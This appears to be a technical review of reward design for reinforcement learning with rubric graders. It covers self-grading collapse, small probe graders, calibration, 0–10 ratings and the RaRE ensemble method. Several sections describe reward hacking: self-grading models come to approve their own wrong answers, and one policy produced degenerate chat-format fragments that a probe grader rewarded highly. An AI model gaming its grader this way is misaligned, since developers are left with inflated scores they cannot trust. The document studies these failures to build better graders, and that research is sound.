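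Freezing the grader prevents only part of the damage from self-grading. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained image generators that score their own output, and compared a frozen scorer with one that shared the generator's trainable weights. No reward gradient passed through either scorer. On a fixed set of good and bad images, the frozen scorer ranked the good image higher 81% of the time throughout training, while the shared scorer fell to 63% (chance is 50%). Accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, fell by 9.4 points with the shared scorer and 7.6 with the frozen one. Most of the loss therefore came from images that exploited fixed weaknesses in the scorer. The proportions may differ for text models.

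Self-grading does not always fail. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B for more than 1,200 steps on HealthBench prompts with physician-written rubrics. The model graded its own responses with its current weights, judging each criterion once, and GRPO used the results as rewards. On HealthBench's hard questions, which were held out of training, GPT-4.1 scored the model at 0.147 before training and 0.486 to 0.500 afterward. A model trained with a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B as its grader reached 0.446. The self-grading model's agreement with physicians did not decline during training.

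Qwen3-32B was a lenient grader from the start. On the hard questions, it scored its own responses at 0.288, almost twice as high as GPT-4.1 did. But GRPO cancels leniency that is equal across a group, and Qwen3-32B agreed with physicians nearly as well as GPT-4.1 did, so it could still tell good responses from bad ones. Cohere's much smaller policy was useless as a grader even when frozen. Despite the success on the benchmark, the self-graded responses grew until they reached the length limit and became less clear and concise.

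### The repairs in Soft-SVeRL

Dash and colleagues combined repeated votes with two additions to the training objective:

objective = writing reward + λᵥ × grading accuracy − λₚ × yes-rate on failed responses

The first addition trains the model as a grader. The model judges examples with known labels and earns a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. It also trains on replay examples, which are its own recent responses, labeled by its own votes. An item with a vote fraction of at least 0.75 becomes a positive example, one with 0.375 or less becomes a negative example, and the code leaves out anything in between. In the Paris response, the first two items would become positive examples and the third would be left out.

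Replay trains the grader on the responses it must currently judge, but the labels contain the grader's own mistakes. If the grader wrongly passes an item in seven of eight votes, it trains on that item as if yes were the correct answer. Chen and Pan tried refreshing a frozen scorer using only its own labels. Its agreement with outside scorers recovered a little after each refresh, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. In Soft-SVeRL, the examples with known labels provide an outside check.

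The second addition lowers the probability of yes votes on responses that failed at least one item. It applies to every item with any yes votes, so in the Paris example it would also discourage the correct, unanimous yes on the three bullet points. This may explain why a strong penalty worked less well than a weak one.

| Training setup | Votes per item | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | 73.89% |
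| Known labels, λₚ = 0.5 | 3 | 74.77% |
| Known labels, λₚ = 0.1 | 3 | 75.56% |
| Known labels and replay | 3 | 76.27% |
| Known labels and replay | 8 | 77.02% |

The repaired model improved instead of collapsing, but these runs lasted only 100 steps, compared with 400 for the failed run. The total gain of 3.1 points is much smaller than the 8.5 points from GPT-OSS-20B after 200 steps. The improvement required correct labels from outside the model, so the model did not learn to grade from its own judgment alone.

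### More votes and a lenient grader

Going from three votes to eight added 0.75 points on IFEval, or about four of its 541 prompts. Dash and colleagues attribute the gain to less sampling noise, but the change also altered the passing rule. If the reward uses the same 0.75 threshold they give for replay, an item needs three yes votes out of three to pass, but only six out of eight. The table shows how often an item passes under each rule.

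| Probability of a yes vote | Passes with 3 votes | Passes with 8 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 96% |

Suppose a correct response has six items, each with a 0.9 probability of a yes vote. It passes all six and earns the full reward 15% of the time if each item needs three of three votes, and 79% of the time if each needs six of eight. The small gain in IFEval could therefore come from a more forgiving rule, less noise or chance. A six-of-eight rule can't have the same pass probabilities as a three-of-three rule, but using the plain vote fraction as each item's score would have avoided the problem.

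The last row also applies to an unmet item that the grader approves 90% of the time. With eight votes, the item passes almost every time, so voting makes the mistake more consistent. Without the threshold, the item would still score about 0.9. No run tested repeated votes without the other repairs, so the results do not show that voting alone can prevent a collapse.

Results from other self-grading methods suggest that repeated votes cannot prevent this collapse. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which a model generated several answers to each question, and training rewarded those that matched the majority. As the votes agreed more and more often on wrong answers, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

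Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar failure in a model that judged its own answers to school math problems. The setup limited written reasoning to keep accuracy low. After two rounds of preference training on its own verdicts, the model approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A frozen copy of the original grader accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% after, so the answers themselves had become better at passing. Even when three models from different families all had to approve, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 44% to 55%. Zhou proves that if all graders respond to the same misleading quality, such as plausibility, any voting rule in which extra yes votes can only help will accept the answers that every grader finds convincing.

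Changing how the grader worked reduced false approvals more than adding votes did. When the prompt told the grader to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the grader had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted 1.2%. Training with rewards from this second method also kept false approvals at zero. The method works for math because the grader can solve the problem and compare two short answers. Many rubric criteria, such as whether an explanation is clear, have no single answer to compare.

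## Small graders read by log-probability or by probe

A separate grader avoids the collapse that self-grading can cause, but it has to judge every criterion for every response, and developers usually use a large model or a paid service. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether much smaller models can do the job. They read the judgments of four open Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in three ways, two of which give soft verdicts.

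### Three readings of one model

The grader always sees the question, the response and one criterion.

For a **generated verdict**, the grader writes 1 or 0 without an explanation. This is an ordinary hard verdict.

For the **log-probability reading**, the prompt asks for "Yes" or "No", and the code compares the probabilities of the two words as the next token:

Δ = ln P(Yes) − ln P(No)

soft verdict = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

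The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here that value equals P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), which is the verdict-token probability in another form.

The **probe** does not use the grader's answer at all. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from those numbers. Xie and colleagues took the hidden state h of the prompt's last token at one layer and computed

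soft verdict = σ(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ + b)

The probe's values of a and b were chosen to match pass-or-fail labels from GPT-4o, and the Qwen model itself was left unchanged. The other two readings rely only on the small model's existing behavior, without GPT-4o's labels.

The tests used two datasets, with GPT-4o's labels as the correct answers for both. The science set has 1,500 questions from the data behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, each with a reference answer and a response by Qwen3-4B. PointRubric has 1,042 general questions, each with six criteria and four responses of deliberately varied quality. The researchers labeled 600 PointRubric verdicts without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the weighted agreement was 90.9%.

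### How accurate each reading is

The measure on the science set is macro-F1, which treats met and unmet criteria as equally important. For each of the two classes,

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly put in the class + wrongly left out)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two values. Suppose 60 of 100 criteria are met and a grader passes all 100. Its accuracy is 60%, but its F1 is 0.75 for met criteria and 0 for unmet ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.38. The PointRubric figures are weighted accuracies, in which mandatory criteria count three times as much as the others.

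| Model | Science, generated | Science, log-probability | Science, probe | PointRubric, generated | PointRubric, log-probability | PointRubric, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 |

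On the science set, the 1.7B model's generated verdicts were right 59% of the time. Nearly all its mistakes were false passes, and judging by the figures, it failed fewer than one in ten of the unmet criteria. Reading its log-probabilities instead hardly helped. Doing so helped a great deal with the 4B and 8B models, and on PointRubric it helped even with the 1.7B model. The gain was small where the generated verdicts were already good, as with the 8B model on PointRubric.

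These gains do not come from soft scores, however, because the table turns each log-probability reading into a hard verdict, a pass if Δ is above 0, which picks the likelier answer. A grader that wrote "Yes" or "No" in reply to the same prompt, without random sampling, would give the same verdict, so the two columns must differ because of the prompt wording, the answer format, unreadable answers or sampling. Forcing a choice between two words is useful in itself, but the table does not show whether the probabilities would make a better reward.

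Macro-F1 may also undervalue the log-probabilities. Suppose the 1.7B model gives met criteria an average of 0.95 and unmet ones 0.80. It then passes everything and has a poor macro-F1, but GRPO could still learn from the gap because it compares responses with one another. Xie and colleagues chose the probe's passing threshold on labeled data, which corrects this kind of leniency, but they did not do the same for the log-probabilities.

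Part of the probe's lead comes from training on GPT-4o's labels. When the researchers fine-tuned the 1.7B model on those labels, the scores for its generated verdicts rose from 0.443 to 0.708 on the science set and from 0.518 to 0.902 on PointRubric, above the probe's 0.875. The probe was still well ahead on the science set, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.767 with labels for only 50 questions.

Some of what the probe learns may be shallow. A probe on the first of the 1.7B model's 28 layers reached 0.738, although one layer is unlikely to be enough to evaluate a scientific argument. The probe could have learned which kinds of criterion responses usually fail, or how reference answers differ in style from Qwen's. Neither cue helps GRPO, which compares one policy's responses to the same prompt. When Xie and colleagues added two other models' responses to the test, the usual probe's macro-F1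 fell from 0.835 to 0.741, but the other two readings still scored 0.424 or less.

### The training runs

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science prompts, with four responses per prompt, and changed only the grader between runs. The probe rewards were weighted averages of the probabilities, with no threshold. For these runs, they fitted the 1.7B probe to 500 newly labeled responses, which cost about $2.43 in GPT-4o calls. After 800 updates, GPT-4o scored each policy on 100 held-out questions.

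| Grader | Grader's macro-F1 on the science set | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | n/a | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B generated verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The 1.7B probe used 2.33 hours of grader time, while the 8B grader with generated verdicts used 24.98, or 10.7 times as much. Whole runs differed much less, at 8.9 hours with the probe and 11.2 with the 8B grader, because grader calls ran in parallel and the rest of training took time in both. Part of the difference in grader time is due to size, since the 8B model has 4.7 times as many parameters.

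The difference in quality is less certain. The intervals for 0.643 and 0.594 overlap, and each score comes from one training run. GPT-4o both supplied the probe's labels and graded the final test, which favors policies trained with the probe. In a blind comparison of 100 cases, the researchers preferred the 1.7B-probe policy's response in 72 and the untrained policy's in 6. They did not run a blind comparison with the policy trained on generated verdicts.

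No run used the log-probability reward, and none rounded the probe's output to 0 or 1. The probe and the 8B grader therefore differ in size, access to GPT-4o's labels, how the code reads the judgment, and softness. A run that rounded the 1.7B probe's verdicts would have isolated the effect of softness. The result is good evidence for using small probes as graders but provides almost no evidence about soft verdicts.

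### Did the larger probes saturate?

The 4B and 8B probes agreed with GPT-4o more closely than the 1.7B probe did, but the policies trained with them scored lower. Xie and colleagues suggest that saturation may be the reason. The larger probes gave nearly every response a reward close to 1, which left GRPO only small differences in reward to learn from. They examined eight groups of four responses per grader, saved at update 800.

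| Grader | Average reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B generated verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

The 8B probe had clearly saturated, but the data do not support the broader explanation well. There are no figures for the 4B probe. The grader with generated verdicts had three times the spread of the 1.7B probe, yet its policy scored lower.

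GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a tiny spread in scores doesn't make its updates tiny. Unless the floor on the standard deviation is unusually high, differences in the fourth decimal place of the 8B probe's scores still produced full-size policy updates.

These rewards come from the end of training, after each policy had trained against its grader for 800 updates. The 8B probe's average reward was 1.000, while GPT-4o gave the same policy 0.506 on the reserved questions. One of the policy's responses was full of repeated fragments of the chat format, and GPT-4o scored it 0. The policy seems to have found a kind of response that the probe overrates, in which case saturation was at least partly a result of the failure. Rewards saved from the first few updates could show whether the probe was saturated from the start.

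### Reward variance and the speed of learning

There is a theoretical reason to worry about saturation at the start. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a grader can rank every response correctly and still teach very slowly. If the responses that the policy is likely to write all get nearly the same reward, the policy barely changes. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

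time ≥ C × V^(−1/3)

V is the variance of the rewards for one prompt under the initial policy, averaged over prompts, and C depends on factors such as response length. Shrinking the spread of the rewards tenfold divides V by 100 and makes this minimum time 4.6 times as long. The bound applies to the true quality of the responses as well as to the grader's reward.

Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong reward model as a proxy for the true reward. They trained five reward models that correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. A sixth reward kept the true ranking but shrank the differences between rewards, so its variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. The true reward rose considerably more slowly when the policy was trained on this sixth reward than on the less accurate models. Across the six rewards,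 the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. With longer training, the policies trained on imperfect rewards stopped improving sooner, and some may get worse.

This result fits the 8B probe imperfectly. The theorem concerns the initial policy, while the saturation data come from update 800. The theorem also describes updates without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and that division cancels uniform compression of the rewards in a group. Most importantly, if the grader had made learning too slow, the policy should have stayed near its starting point with a low reward, but the 8B probe's policy more than doubled its score and reached the maximum reward.

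Measuring the reward's variance before training is still sensible and takes little compute. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, measured it when training models to write practice problems of suitable difficulty for another model, the solver. Running the solver several times on every new problem was too slow, so they used a probe that predicts whether a problem will be hard but solvable. They found that a probe can classify a test set well and be well calibrated, yet give almost the same reward to everything the current policy writes. So they computed the variance of the exact reward on a sample of the untrained policy's outputs to help choose the probe. Their main reward was the probe's logit, the sum before the sigmoid, because it keeps more range than the probability. When GRPO is used with a rubric reward, the variance should be measured within each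 prompt, since differences between prompts cancel.

### What calibration a probe reward needs

Xie and colleagues call their probes calibrated, but they only fitted the classifier and then chose a layer and a passing threshold on labeled data. The threshold has no effect on a soft reward. They do not report how often criteria given a probability of 0.7 were met.

One step in the fitting even moves the probabilities away from the true frequencies. To balance the two classes, the training loss gave met criteria a different weight from unmet ones. If that weight is r, a probe that fits perfectly returns

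rp / (rp + 1 − p)

instead of the true probability p. With 60% of criteria met, a balancing weight would be 0.67, and the probe would report 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as 0.22, 0.50 and 0.86. This distortion is mild, and a developer who knows r can undo it exactly.

Graders used without any fitting can be much further off. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 rate conversations with a technical-support chatbot from 1 to 4 on nine questions. A small neural network, trained on 741 ratings of artificial conversations, then used the probabilities of all the possible answers to predict what each human judge would say. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in predicting how satisfied people were with 223 real conversations.

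| Prediction | Error in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's most likely rating | 1.19 |
| GPT-3.5's expected score | 0.90 |
| The same number every time | 0.82 |
| Network using the probabilities for that question | 0.78 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.42 |

The raw expected score was a worse predictor than a constant. Its error varied between questions, from 0.80 for whether the chatbot gave citations to 1.73 for redundancy, so one correction for the whole rubric would not have worked. After training, the network's probabilities were within about 0.05 of the observed frequencies on the artificial conversations, but its predictions of satisfaction on the real ones correlated at only 0.35 with the judges' ratings. Hashemi and colleagues did not test it on choosing between similar answers, which GRPO requires. They also warned that its accuracy might not last once people or models start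 writing to score well on it.

More recent work shows the same gap between calibration and usefulness. *Calibrating LLM Judges* describes linear probes that estimate how likely a grader is to have chosen the better of two responses. The training loss was the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The next table gives the average calibration error for a 70-billion-parameter Llama grader. The first row uses the same kind of data that the probe was trained on.

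| Test set | Confidence stated by the grader | Share of ten votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe took about a tenth of the computation of ten votes and was far better calibrated on the first two sets. On RewardBench, where the grader is right more often, the probe's confidence was too low. On JudgeBench, it gave a correct choice more confidence than a wrong one only 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. If the grader changes, the probe may need retraining.

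A grader used for a rubric reward needs to be calibrated on the responses the policy is currently writing. Xie and colleagues state that a fitted probe can be reused for later runs in the same rubric setting without recalibration, but their own figures are a reason to doubt this. At update 800, the 1.7B probe's average reward was 0.911, while GPT-4o gave the same policy 0.643. The two averages come from different questions and the sample of rewards is small, but with the 8B probe the gap grew to 0.49.

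A gap in the average is mainly a warning, because GRPO subtracts anything that all responses in a group share. But the difference between two responses on the same criterion has to be right. If the probe scores one response 0.3 higher, that response should meet the criterion 30 percentage points more often. As the worked calculation showed, a criterion gets the wrong weight if these differences are too large or too small. In datasets like RaR-Science, each criterion belongs to one question, so a developer has to pool similar criteria, such as all the calculation steps or all the pitfalls, to check the differences.

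A check with 1,500 fresh labels from GPT-4o would cost about a dollar at the price Xie and colleagues paid. Splitting the labels across three kinds of criterion and five ranges of probability gives 100 for each combination, enough to measure a frequency near 0.7 to within about 0.05. Repeating the check every hundred updates or so would add little to the cost of a run.

The fix depends on the error. If the probe still orders responses correctly but exaggerates the differences, rescaling its logits is enough. If the policy has found bad responses that the probe scores highly, rescaling can't help because it doesn't change the order. The developer then needs labels for those responses and a new probe. When Wolf and colleagues used a single fixed probe, their policy drifted toward writing about one topic. They reduced the drift by training new probes, using problems that the previous probe had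 rated highly but that turned out badly as negative examples. Using the lowest score from several probes also reduced it.

Keeping the probed model frozen is a separate precaution. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false claims. The rewards came from probes that imitate a Gemini grader with web search at about a ninetieth of the cost. They checked the probes' calibration before training and read the hidden states from the original Gemma rather than the copy being trained. The policy therefore could not raise its reward by changing its own hidden states, though it could still write text that a frozen probe overrates, as the policy trained with the 8B probe apparently did.

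### Ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion

A developer who wants finer rewards without probabilities or a probe can ask the grader for a numerical rating. The rating measures how fully a response meets a criterion, not how uncertain the grader is. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion. They trained two small policies on medical and science questions with two graders, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, using GRPO with groups of eight. This gave eight settings, each with two test sets.

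With true-or-false verdicts, 26% to 38% of response pairs tied, and all eight rewards were equal in 3% to 8% of groups. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and fewer groups with equal rewards in seven. Policies trained with ratings scored higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a result at least that favorable to ratings would occur 23% of the time. Policies trained with ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, by an average of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in three of eight with the 3B grader.

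Better accuracy does not explain the gains from ratings. Ratings helped most with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, but it was less accurate with them in all four of its settings, measured against three stronger models. The 3B grader was more accurate with ratings in three of four settings. The comparison is loose because a rating that is off by one point counts as 90% right, while a true-or-false verdict counts as either right or wrong.

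The order of the answer may matter as much as the scale. In the published prompts, the true-or-false grader explains first and then decides, while the rating prompt lists the score before the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also tested true-or-false verdicts given before the explanation, and these usually trained better policies than verdicts given after it. Setting those scores beside the ratings gives a different picture:

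| Grader | Ratings against verdict after explanation | Ratings against verdict before explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | ahead in 3 of 8 | ahead in 0 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ahead in 7 of 8 | ahead in 7 of 8 |

Ratings still helped the stronger grader. For the weaker one, a plain verdict given first was better every time.

Fewer ties also don't necessarily bring the higher variance that Razin and colleagues recommend. If four responses get verdicts of 1, 1, 0 and 0, two of the six pairs tie and the variance is 0.25. If they get ratings of 7, 6, 4 and 3, no pairs tie, but the variance is only 0.025 after the ratings are divided by 10. GRPO makes up for the smaller spread by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but an algorithm without this step would learn more slowly from the ratings.

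Ties may also do less harm than their number suggests. In one medical setting, when GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false verdicts without explanations, 69% of pairs were tied and 39% of groups were uniform over the first 80 updates, compared with 35% and 6% when it explained first. The trained policies still performed about the same on the two medical test sets, scoring 0.262 and 0.323 without grader explanations and 0.261 and 0.321 with them.

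## Weighting graders by confidence and dropping disagreements

When one grader supplies the whole reward, training passes its mistakes directly to the policy. A grader from another developer may make different mistakes. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) combined two graders in a method called Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles (RaRE), which weights the graders using token probabilities and drops responses on which they disagree strongly.

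They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards* with five graders, one per run. HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.257 before training. Gunjal and colleagues had found that rubrics reduce the differences between policies trained with graders of different sizes, but the choice of grader clearly still matters a lot even when the rubric is fixed.

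### From two ratings to one reward

Each grader reads the response and the whole rubric, then returns one rating from 1 to 5 without an explanation. The code reads the probabilities of the five digits and computes the expected score E, as in G-Eval. It also computes how widely the probabilities are spread:

variance = p(1) × (1 − E)² + p(2) × (2 − E)² + … + p(5) × (5 − E)²

weight = 1 / (1 + variance)

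reward = (weight₁E₁ + weight₂E₂) / (5 × (weight₁ + weight₂))

The variance is 0 if the grader puts all its probability on one rating. It reaches its maximum of 4 when the grader splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, so the weights lie between 0.2 and 1. The table shows made-up figures for a confident grader and a divided one.

| | Confident grader | Divided grader |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 | 0, 0, 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0, 0.45, 0.10, 0.45, 0 |
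| Expected score | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Weight | 0.91 | 0.53 |

The confident grader gets 63% of the total weight, and the reward is 0.73, compared with 0.70 for a plain average. The 1 in the denominator keeps the weighting mild. Textbook inverse-variance weighting omits it, which would give the confident grader 90% of the weight and raise the reward to 0.78. That formula is the best way to combine independent, unbiased measurements with known error variances. But a grader's variance only measures how widely its probabilities are spread across ratings, not its error, so the milder version is safer.

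The weights are also relative, so if both graders are equally unsure, the reward is their plain average and affects the policy as much as a reward from two confident graders. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes this as a general problem with GRPO, which standardizes all the rewards in a group as if they were equally trustworthy. A confusing response with an extreme score can then get the largest advantage. The paper reweights the advantages themselves.

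### When the confident grader is wrong

One training prompt asked whether a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother may be overridden. An essential rubric item required the response to state clearly that the refusal should not be overridden. The response argued that overriding it could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini's expected score was 4.99. The other grader, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gave 1.96.

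An expected score of 4.99 leaves almost no probability for ratings below 5, so GPT-4o-mini's weight must be close to 1. Liu and colleagues do not report DeepSeek's variance. If that variance was 1, DeepSeek's weight was 0.5 and the reward was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for a plain average and 0.39 for DeepSeek alone. Weighting by confidence made the error worse, and even if DeepSeek had been just as confident, the reward would only have fallen to about the plain average.

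Confident mistakes like this are common. In Landesberg's pairwise comparisons, responses given an average token probability of 3% were the better ones 31% of the time. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) tested three Qwen3.5 graders that wrote an analysis before each verdict. A correct verdict had a higher token probability than a wrong one only 32% to 49% of the time, where chance is 50%. With GPT-4.1-mini, over 99% of the probabilities were above 0.999, which would make RaRE's weights almost equal. But RaRE's graders skip the analysis, and at least some of their ratings are less certain.

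### Giving disputed responses no update

RaRE also drops responses on which the graders disagree too much, which would have excluded the bone marrow response. The code divides the gap between the two expected scores by 4, the length of the scale, and compares the result with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.30, it drops any response on which the graders differ by more than 1.2 points. To drop a response, the code replaces its reward with the average of the group's undisputed rewards, which makes its advantage zero.

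The next table puts the bone marrow response, D, in a group with three made-up responses.

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Reward after dropping D | Advantage after dropping D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.09 | 0.60 | +1.07 |
| B | 0.56 | −0.20 | 0.56 | +0.53 |
| C | 0.40 | −1.35 | 0.40 | −1.60 |
| D | 0.79 | +1.46 | 0.52 | 0 |

Without dropping, training would mainly reinforce D and slightly discourage B. Dropping D also corrects the comparison among the other three.

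The substituted reward equals the mean, which lowers the standard deviation and makes the other advantages 15% larger than in a group of three. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), which uses the same substitution to train robots, treats this as harmless scaling but discards any group of eight with more than two unreliable rewards. RaRE's formula has no such limit and is undefined if the graders disagree on every response. The RaRE paper describes group normalization, but its listed settings turn reward scaling off, so it is unclear whether the runs divided by the standard deviation at all.

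RaRE's weights depend only on the variance within each grader, while dropping depends only on the gap between graders. If the code picked a grader at random and then drew a rating from that grader's probabilities, the variance of the result would be the average variance within graders plus the variance between their expected scores, as with chains of reasoning. These are 0.50 and 0.25 in the example with the confident and the divided grader. For the bone marrow response, the variance between graders alone is 2.30. Repeated samples from one grader can't show that another would have rated the response 3 points lower.

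A gap between two graders' ratings can reflect a difference in overall leniency rather than a disagreement about a particular response. In four runs with pairs of graders, the code dropped 25% of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases, so it is evidently more lenient. GRPO cancels uniform leniency, but the dropping rule compares raw ratings. If one grader rated every response 1.3 points higher than the other, the code would drop them all, even though the graders agreed perfectly on the order. Subtracting each grader's group average before comparing the ratings would avoid this.

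### HealthBench results

The table gives the HealthBench scores of the trained policies. The intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts.

| Reward | Graders | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grader | Gemini | 0.296 | 0.286–0.307 |
| Single grader | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.328–0.349 |
| Single grader | GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.329–0.349 |
| Plain average | Gemini, DeepSeek | 0.307 | 0.297–0.317 |
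| Plain average with dropping | Gemini, DeepSeek | 0.347 | 0.337–0.357 |
| Plain average with dropping | DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini | 0.295 | not reported |
| Confidence weighting | DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini | 0.330 | 0.320–0.339 |
| Confidence weighting with dropping | DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini | 0.364 | 0.353–0.374 |

Google's service did not return Gemini's token probabilities, so the main soft and hard ensembles used different pairs of graders. GPT-4o-mini was a much better training grader than Gemini, so the rise from 0.307 to 0.330 is weak evidence that confidence weighting helps.

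In the fairer comparison, which uses DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini with dropping in both runs, soft ratings raised the score from 0.295 to 0.364. But this switch replaces whole-number ratings with expected scores and equal weights with confidence weights, and it also changes which responses the code drops, since whole-number ratings can't differ by 1.3 points. No run used expected scores with equal weights, so the separate effect of the weights is unknown. Strangely, the hard version scored more than 4 points below either grader alone.

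Dropping disagreements raised the score by 4.0 points with one pair and 3.4 with the other. In another run, GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward, and DeepSeek served only to identify disputed responses. That policy scored 0.342, 0.3 points above the one trained with GPT-4o-mini and no dropping. This small gain suggests that removing unreliable rewards doesn't fully explain the larger ones.

### How much the training runs vary

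Liu and colleagues tried several dropping thresholds with Gemini and DeepSeek, testing on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. Each HealthBench score appears to come from a single training run, and judging from the ablations, runs seem to vary a lot.

| Threshold | Responses dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |

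It is hard to see why dropping 2% of responses would lower the score by 4 points when dropping 5% raises it by 1.6. This pair gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so the gap divided by the length of the scale is 0.22 for ratings two points apart and 0.33 for three. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 therefore both drop responses whose ratings differ by at least three points. The two runs seem to have followed the same rule, yet their scores differ by 2.9 points, which is more than RaRE's 2.5-point lead over the best single grader.

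A test of the weighting formula supports the same conclusion. Using the probability of the most likely rating as the weight lowered the score from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained policy. In the example with the confident and the divided grader, this change would move the reward by less than 0.01, so the drop is more likely due to a failed run than a bad formula.

Two checks support RaRE. In the first, the researchers chose the threshold for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini on half of HealthBench, and the policy scored 0.362 on the other half. In the second, they had GLM-5.3-Flash regrade the saved responses, because GPT-4o-mini had been both a training grader and the HealthBench grader. RaRE still came first with 0.355, ahead of DeepSeek alone with 0.332. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini fell to 0.308. The plain average with dropping fell to 0.322, below DeepSeek alone, so its original lead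 may have depended on which model graded the test.

RaRE's grader calls cost $4.46 per run. Using GPT-4o as a single grader cost $18.42 per run and led to a lower score.

On GPQA Diamond, the science test, RaRE scored 41.2% and the best single grader 40.6%, averaged over five training runs. The test half has only 99 questions, so the difference is about half a question and is not statistically significant. In a retest of one policy per method on all 198 questions, with ten orders of the answer choices, RaRE scored 39.3% and the best single-grader policies 38.4%. GPQA gives better evidence that dropping disagreements helps. Confidence weighting alone scored 37.2%, so dropping added 4 points, and the five runs make this gain less likely to be chance.

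### Different graders make many of the same mistakes

The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek produced a policy between the two single-grader policies, much closer to the worse one. How much another grader can add depends on how often the graders are wrong about the same responses. A common measure is

effective number of graders = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, ten graders count as ten. Repeated verdicts from one very consistent grader have a ρ close to 1, so ten of them count as little more than one.

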